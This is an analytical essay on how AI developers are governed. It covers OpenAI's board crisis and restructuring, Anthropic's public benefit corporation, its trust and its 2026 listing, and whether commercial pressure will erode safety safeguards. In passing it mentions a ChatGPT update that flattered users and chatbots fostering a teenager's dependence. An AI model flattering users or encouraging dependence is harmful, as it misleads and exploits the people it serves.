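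On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman returned four days later, after this revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

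The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of profit defeating safety, as people often claim. A law firm's review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so safety may have been part of the distrust. The directors never told staff about a specific danger, and staff might have reacted differently if they had. The episode shows that a board may be unable to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive if staff and investors prefer him.

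Investors also pressed OpenAI to change its structure. In December 2024 the company proposed a reorganisation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but lose control, and part of its 2025 funding deal depended on a new structure. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's assets serve private interests, so OpenAI could not safely ignore them.

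In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The profit cap disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
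- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can demand safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The condition about the mission is unusually strict because it removes the shareholders' side of v × g from the directors' decisions about safety. But somebody still has to decide which decisions concern safety. For example, OpenAI could easily have treated the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users as a matter of tone. The boards of the foundation and the company also began with almost the same members, so most of the foundation's directors would be supervising themselves. The main exception was the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter,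 who joined only the foundation's board but could attend the company's board meetings.

### What a public benefit corporation can and cannot do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. The form mostly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with the sale of Twitter. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

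The law does not say how much weight those interests deserve. In the earlier invented example of a growth shortfall, the safeguard cost the firm $60 million and saved it $35 million, while dropping it would cost other people $70 million on average. If directors give harm to others a weight of w, where 1 means that it counts as much as the firm's own losses, they keep the safeguard when:

35 + 70w > 60

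Directors would keep the safeguard if they set w above about 0.36. Directors who set w at 0.2 would drop it and could still say they had balanced the interests involved.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against other interests, and their decisions are hard for an outsider to challenge. The law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a product can sue over the injury but not over the directors' failure to balance. The board and a simple majority of the voting shares can end the company's public benefit status, unless its charter sets a higher bar.

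There is little experience with publicly traded public benefit corporations. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few examples, all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of this structure, which may make raising money slightly more expensive.

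### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Normally, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. So in 2023 the company created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave it a class of stock with the power to elect directors.

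Anthropic's board chose the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust was to choose one of the company's five directors at first, and three later, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman are lawyers who helped design the trust, so they know its terms well but are not neutral about its merits.

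By the time Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share ends if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

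The trustees have no authority over the company's strategy or daily management, according to the filing described in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Accounts differ on whether they can stop a particular decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says they can block important decisions. Morley and colleagues, who are lawyers, mention only a right to advance notice of certain major actions, as does Anthropic's own 2023 account. The lawyers' version is more specific and probably right, at least for 2023. If the trustees object to an action after receiving notice, they can press the directors they appointed to oppose it, or replace those directors.

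The filing also limits the trust's control of its fourth seat. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch. If the trust chooses this director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If employees side with the committee, the trust is left with three directors that it alone chose, the same number as the founders elect. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

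The trust has had little time to use its majority. It seems to have filled its fourth seat in April 2026 and lost a director to resignation in May. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive could break a tied vote while the seat was empty, and it was still empty in late October. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February, when the trust existed but had not yet appointed most of the directors. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, so it does not show that the trust failed.

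#### How shareholders could change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend Anthropic's trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power.

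*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders cannot judge how easily because Anthropic has not published the details. The unpublished voting threshold matters a great deal. If the failsafe still applies, requires 75% of the votes and counts the founders' share, outside investors could never abolish the trust on their own, since they have only 49.9%. The founders could abolish it with the support of half of the outside votes. Under those assumptions, the trust would be well protected from impatient investors but much less protected from founders who changed their minds.

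#### Purpose and profit in the listing documents

According to the registration statement, Anthropic must balance investors' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The statement does not promise that safety will come first. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. A company that believes this will be very reluctant to accept delays caused by safeguards.

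Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety. Its membership supports this view. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research centre. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Such people may be better than specialists at resisting a chief executive, but they would depend more on others to tell them when a model was dangerous.

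### Whether such structures can hold

The case for these structures rests on four claims:

1. Firms drop useful safeguards mainly because the people in charge benefit from growth.
2. People who don't benefit from growth will give more weight to harm to others.
3. They will find out in time that a safeguard is in danger.
4. They can make the company keep it, and nobody can remove them first.

The claim about growth fits some cases, such as Instagram's delay over private accounts for teenagers, but not Musk's rule changes at Twitter, which owed more to his beliefs. A structure that protects a founder from investors does not protect against the founder's own mistakes. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their financial motive but would not stop them from wrongly believing that speed is good for humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told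 ABC News that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. Trustees who come from other fields and elect their own successors are a reasonable safeguard against such mistaken beliefs, if they are willing to disagree with the founders.

Part-time overseers can struggle to learn of problems in time because most of what they know comes from the managers they oversee. Toner said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, but Morley and colleagues report that the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Those exceptions seem fair. The greater difficulty is that trustees can't request a test result they have never heard of. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and in October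 2026 both its members were directors the trust had appointed, which gives the trust's side regular information about safety and risk. Outside evaluators who reported directly to the trustees would help more.

OpenAI's staff revolt is the main reason to doubt that overseers can enforce a decision. Anthropic's employee vote formally gives its staff power similar to what OpenAI's staff took for themselves. Employees who own shares may dislike a costly delay as much as investors do. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, so they might support the trust against managers who abandoned that concern. Delaying one model also asks much less of staff than dismissing a popular chief executive, which is a good argument for a committee like OpenAI's that can halt a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors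 should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Neither company has publicly faced that situation.

Enforcement is weakest where it depends on the company and its shareholders. Morley and colleagues say that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. They mention no such right for the public, although the trust exists for humanity's benefit. OpenAI's foundation has stronger outside supervision because it is a charity and the attorneys general can act for the public. They have already made OpenAI give up a plan that investors wanted. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they may know too little about AI to challenge a company's claim that a model is safe. Anthropic could partly make up for its weaker supervision by publishing the trust agreement and the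 majority needed to change it, as loops has urged. Outsiders could then at least tell when someone had altered the structure.

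## Does the record of social platforms predict what AI developers will do?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to choose in public between a safety delay and a revenue target, so any forecast of what they would do must rest partly on how other companies behaved. The argument from social platforms runs as follows:

1. Platforms adopted, dropped and restored costly safeguards as their commercial goals changed.
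2. AI developers face similar commercial pressure.
3. Their safeguards carry similar costs.
4. Nothing else holds those safeguards in place.
5. Therefore, AI developers will loosen their safeguards under pressure and restore them after visible harm.

Like any analogy, this one could fail even if all four premises were true, because the two industries may differ in a way that nobody listed. The premise that nothing else holds the safeguards in place is also stronger than necessary, since the argument would still work if laws and boards existed but were too weak to outweigh a missed target.

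### How closely platforms followed their goals

The best evidence that commercial goals shape safeguards comes from Instagram, where the growth team's objection delayed private accounts for teenagers and a 1% loss of advertising revenue was one reason the company gave up on hiding like counts. Commercial goals explain much less at Twitter, where Musk's beliefs account for most of the rule changes, or at Facebook after the 2020 election, when executives feared Republican politicians at least as much as slower growth. A company's targets are therefore a fair guide to what it will do with features that measurably reduce use but a poor guide to its rules about speech, and AI developers have both kinds of safeguard.

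Much of the Instagram evidence also comes from lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers had no reason to quote documents in which a product team accepted slower growth to keep a safeguard, so Instagram probably gave up fewer safeguards for growth than it appears from the court record.

Platforms restored safeguards at different speeds. Facebook brought back emergency measures on the day of the Capitol attack. Instagram's researchers recommended private accounts for teenagers in 2019, but the company did not give them to all its teenage users until 2024. Twitter never replaced its Trust and Safety Council. The speed seems to have depended on how visible the harm was and whether anyone could penalize the company for it.

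### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81 billion in the largest listing on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The shares closed the first day 17% higher (AP, 2026, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*). Axios had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. There is no obvious sign of such a discount in the price, though nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same business.

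Anthropic is now a listed company with quarterly forecasts to meet, and firms that only just met such targets had more injuries. Its growth was already slowing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The table combines their figures with the operating loss that Landymore (2026) gave in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

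| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17bn in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50bn a year at the rate in late November |
| Recent growth | 47% in a quarter, down from 144% | Roughly none in two months |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Money available | $146.6bn before the listing, including a credit line | About $130bn |

OpenAI's figures come from leaks and are only roughly comparable with Anthropic's, which come from a securities filing. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But its total was about 20% below its internal expectation, which implies a target of more than $60 billion. In Cyert and March's terms, OpenAI has fallen below its aspiration level. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It had earlier sought $30 billion, according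 to Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), and it plans to list its shares in 2027.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is about to run out of money. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year, and its reserves would last nearly three years at that rate. Mowshowitz calculates that, before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The studies of firms that cut safety because they were short of cash therefore apply poorly to both companies.

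Anthropic is under pressure mainly because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Yicai reports that about $448 billion falls due by the end of 2030, so payments after the first year will average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic can't cover that from sales at their present level. The burden may turn out smaller, since $214 billion of the total still depends on conditions or carries a right to withdraw. Even so, the contracts in effect commit the company to growing, and managers can't reduce them after a bad year as they could a growth target.

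### Would investors tolerate a costly promise?

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that this kind of pressure leaves a developer no real choice. Gallagher treats the later history of the companies' safety policies as support for their view. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Training a leading model costs so much that only very large investors and technology companies can pay for it or supply the computing power.
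2. A backer would be foolish to spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for reasons beyond legal liability, when a less cautious developer would sell it.
3. A developer that insists on costly precautions will therefore lose its money and computing power and fall behind.
4. The developers still at the front will be those that behave like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe.

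Hermle and Leicht cited OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, when Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff. They expected voluntary policies and unusual company structures to give way in the same way, but made an exception for technical work that makes models more predictable, because backers also want predictable models.

Those who predicted that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause were right, but that doesn't show they were right about the cause. Karnofsky explained the change by what rivals would do, and there is no public evidence that an investor or supplier asked for it. Some investors have favoured caution, as when OpenAI's investors objected to erotic chats. Others paid a high price for Anthropic's shares after the company had told them that it might delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, as Sharma describes. They had also read in Anthropic's registration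 statement that its founders could outvote them, so they could not expect to overrule a delay. But they may have bought because they didn't think a serious delay was likely.

Competition also constrains companies less than the argument assumes. A company with huge reserves and a secure founder can survive for years without maximizing profit. Events so far fit a weaker version of the argument, in which backers accept precautions as long as the developer stays near the front. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic gave up a military contract worth about 1% of a year's revenue, but neither has kept a promise that could make it fall behind.

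Suppliers of computing power may not need to demand anything. Sharma advises boards to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, starting with the computing bills that would continue. For Anthropic, the payments due over 90 days come to about $17 billion. It could afford that several times over, but it might not be able to withstand the loss of growth.

### What business customers will pay for

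The users of a social platform mostly don't pay for it, and the advertisers who do pay mostly don't suffer the harm. AI developers sell much of their product to businesses, which pay for it and can also be harmed by it. If an AI agent deletes a company's files or leaks its customers' data, the company bears the damage and can switch to another developer. This raises b, the commercial benefit of the safeguard, much as an employer's share of the cost of injuries gave private equity owners a reason to prevent them. Anthropic, which Landymore describes as dominating the business market, also received the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, but businesses may simply choose it because its models write code well.

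Customers want safeguards against harm to themselves. A drug company gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus, and it loses something whenever the filter blocks its own chemists. Business customers will therefore probably support reliability and data security much more than limits on dangerous knowledge, and they have little reason to support a pause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that models had become much more careful about dangerous questions, but she wondered whether developers would rethink this as they faced open Chinese models that answer anything.

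Consumer chatbots also earn money differently from platforms. A platform can sell advertising against every extra minute, whereas a chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing more for an extra hour and uses up computing power. A reminder to take a break might even save the developer money. This difference shrinks if the chatbot carries advertisements, and OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". As that business grows, the value OpenAI places on a teenager's extra hour, v, will get closer to Instagram's.

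### What a delay costs

Customers can leave an AI developer within months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to several unpopular versions of its Opus model and to an impressive release by OpenAI. Anthropic also gave up about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters through price cuts and discounts. OpenAI struggled in the autumn, when some early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and Google's new model began to take market share.

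Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between those quarters. As a rough upper estimate, a three-month delay would have cost the company all of that growth, or about 32% of its third-quarter revenue. The true loss would be smaller, because new customers also sign up for existing models. But even a tenth of the estimate would be about 3% of revenue, and Instagram put off private accounts over a predicted loss of 2.2% of daily teenage users after five years. For pauses, the comparison with platforms therefore probably understates the temptation to loosen the safeguards that require them.

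The other side of the keep-or-drop rule, the loss a safeguard could prevent, has grown too. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed it would be an expected loss of $15 billion. On these figures, Anthropic would gain from a delay that cost $5.4 billion if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

That is a reason for caution, but it has limits. The company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people are hurt. Delaying a release may also remove little of the risk if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. And there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is, so managers who want to release a model can easily choose a low estimate.

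### Harm that comes too late to learn from

Harm can lead a company to restore a safeguard only if somebody notices it, connects it to the company, and can still demand a fix. Harm from chatbots usually meets these conditions, though sometimes only after a lawsuit, but the worst harms from AI may not. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) charts the length of such warnings, which run to 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Lawyers write these warnings to protect a company from its own investors, so their length is weak evidence of how great the danger is. But if Anthropic is right that such a catastrophe is possible, restoring a safeguard afterwards might help nobody.

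Other failures are hard to see. If a developer skips a test for a dangerous ability, there is no immediate effect and no customer loses a feature. Gallagher describes how Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson first replied that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had done further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Google may well have tested the updated mode properly, but outsiders had a reason to ask only because one score had jumped.

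David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote when he resigned in October that the company looks for problems after launch and improves its protections in response. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He said the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. If each failure did twice the damage of the one before, the fifth would do more than the first four combined, even if OpenAI fixed each one. Robinson wants AI developers to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, where operators try to prevent the first accident.

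OpenAI can reply that some problems appear only in use, so a long delay would postpone their discovery. This is a good argument when the problem is a chatbot's flattery or false refusals, but a bad one when the failure cannot be reversed.

### When safety staff resign

Many AI researchers took their jobs partly because they worry about the technology, a motive that is less common among people who sell advertising. These researchers are also scarce and expensive to replace, so in theory an employer that wants to retain them has to keep some of its safety promises.

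Two resignations in 2026 drew wide attention. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). David Robinson left OpenAI the next month after three and a half years and 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, described him as the latest of several technology workers to quit over AI safety. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

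Neither resignation clearly changed a safeguard. Anthropic went ahead with its listing two months after Coxon left, and investors paid more than it had first asked. OpenAI acted cautiously around the time of Robinson's departure. The News International described it as pausing training, and KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) said it had delayed a model over safety concerns. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was loosening all its safeguards, but there is no sign that Robinson's departure caused the delay.

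A threat to resign can restrain a company when many people make it together. OpenAI's staff used such a threat to get Sam Altman back in 2023, though their target was the board that was supposed to oversee him. A person who has already left can no longer make that threat. The company also loses somebody who would have argued for the next safeguard, and the colleagues who remain are, on average, probably more comfortable with how the company works. Cyert and March would expect the safety goal to weaken as a result.

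An employee who resigns can still tell outsiders what they know. Frances Haugen's documents helped the public understand Facebook's decisions, but the states' settlement with Meta came five years after she made them public. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. No connection between those dismissals and Robinson's departure has emerged, and a company is entitled to protect its secrets. But employees who fear dismissal may say less, in which case outsiders would learn of a dropped safeguard later. On balance, scattered resignations seem more likely to remove a restraint than to add one, while making its removal easier to notice.

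### What else holds the safeguards in place

Law and lawsuits protect chatbot users much more than they protect people a dangerous model might harm. OpenAI has kept and expanded its protections for teenagers since the Raine family sued, and X kept its option to report misinformation only in the European Union, where dropping it carried a legal risk. A lawsuit needs a victim and a traceable cause, and skipping a safety test does not produce either. California makes the largest developers follow the frameworks they publish, and Europe's fines are large enough to matter, but both jurisdictions let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

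In 2024 two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued that AI companies couldn't be trusted to govern themselves. AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* cited them in support of binding law and called the companies' scaling policies unenforceable. The policies were unenforceable then, but new laws have since made that too strong a claim about published frameworks. It still holds for any promise that a company leaves out of its legal documents.

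Company structures are harder to judge because no missed target has tested them. OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can appoint most of the directors. According to Sharma, the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October lets outside shareholders sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford such a stake at Anthropic's valuation, so enforcement depends mainly on the trustees, the company and its founders.

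The premise that nothing else keeps safeguards in place is therefore wrong about protections for teenagers, half right about testing, and nearly right about pauses.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers give their rivals' conduct as a main reason for loosening safeguards, so it matters how their commitments depend on what rivals do. Meta's settlement and the AI frameworks both contain commitments of this kind, but they work in opposite directions. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram by default for five years whatever TikTok does, and a stricter limit applies if its rivals accept similar duties. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may reduce them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

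Other developers could also adopt a clause like OpenAI's. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and each promises only to stay above the least careful company in the market. If a newcomer releases a model with safeguards rated 2, all three could fall to 3 without breaking their promises. OpenAI's clause has further conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, whereas a court can check whether Meta has met its conditions.

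It is sometimes reasonable to let a developer loosen its safeguards because competitors have weaker ones. If a hacker can get the same help from another model, a refusal by OpenAI may protect nobody. But competitors' weaker safeguards don't justify loosening protections against harm that a company does to its own users. ChatGPT encouraging a lonely teenager's dependence is no safer because another company's companion app is poorly safeguarded. A fixed minimum, like Meta's, therefore suits chatbot protections well, while the usefulness of limits on dangerous abilities depends on what other developers allow.

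Anthropic's promises about rivals may soon be tested. They apply only to highly capable models, defined in part by AI having dramatically sped up progress. Yicai reports that Anthropic's amended filing defined this as two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. The company warned investors that it might reach that point soon, although it had not found that any existing model had done so. Even then, its promises would not require it to delay if it were in a close race with one careless rival.

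One internal check applies to that case. According to Sharma, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers create, its board and its trust must both approve the report on those risks. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as showing how it will use its discretion. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it wants any wider plan to control the pace of development to cover the whole industry.

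### Predictions to the end of 2027

The platforms' record supports different predictions for different safeguards. The predictions in the table run to the end of 2027, by which time Anthropic will have published several quarters of results as a listed company and OpenAI expects to have listed too. A company is under "pressure" here if it has missed its own revenue target or the analysts' forecast. Anyone checking the predictions should establish whether a company was under pressure before looking at what it did with its safeguards, because otherwise almost any outcome will seem to fit.

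Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful way to test the effect of commercial pressure. In early December 2026, OpenAI was well below its target, while Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price. If commercial pressure matters most, OpenAI should loosen its safeguards first. The comparison will be imperfect because the two companies also differ in their leaders, products and structures.

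The forecast about pause commitments is the most likely to be right, because a pause would hurt a developer's business more than the other safeguards would and almost nothing enforces the commitment. The forecast about staffing is the least certain, because developers seldom publish how many people work on safety, and outsiders can mistake a reorganisation for a cut or miss a cut that a reorganisation hides.

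| Safeguard | Cost to the developer | Who would notice its loss | Expected path | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot protections for teenagers | Some lost use, and more as advertising grows | Parents, outside testers and lawyers, usually within months | Stay on by default at OpenAI but work unevenly; tighten within weeks of a widely reported death or lawsuit | OpenAI makes them opt-in, or leaves a publicised failure uncorrected for six months |
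| Chatbot limits for adults | Lost use among the largest group of customers | Few people until there is a scandal | At least one leading developer under pressure loosens its limits on sexual or emotional conversations | Developers under pressure keep or tighten these limits without a lawsuit, scandal or new law |
| Pre-release testing | Days or weeks of delay for each model | Specialists who read safety reports; perhaps nobody if a company reuses old tests | Published frameworks remain, but more updates rely on tests of earlier models | A developer under pressure gives outside evaluators more time, or the power to hold a release, when no law requires it |
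| Pause commitments | Up to about a third of a quarter's revenue for a three-month delay | Staff and policy specialists | No leading developer restores an unconditional promise; voluntary pauses last weeks and mostly follow incidents | A developer with close rivals misses its revenue target because it held back a finished model for 90 days, without an incident or legal order |
| Safety staffing | Salaries, which are small beside computing bills | Colleagues first, then reporters when people resign | Most jobs survive, but more safety staff report to product managers; general layoffs cut safety teams about as deeply as others | A developer makes large layoffs but spares its safety teams and leaves them a separate budget |
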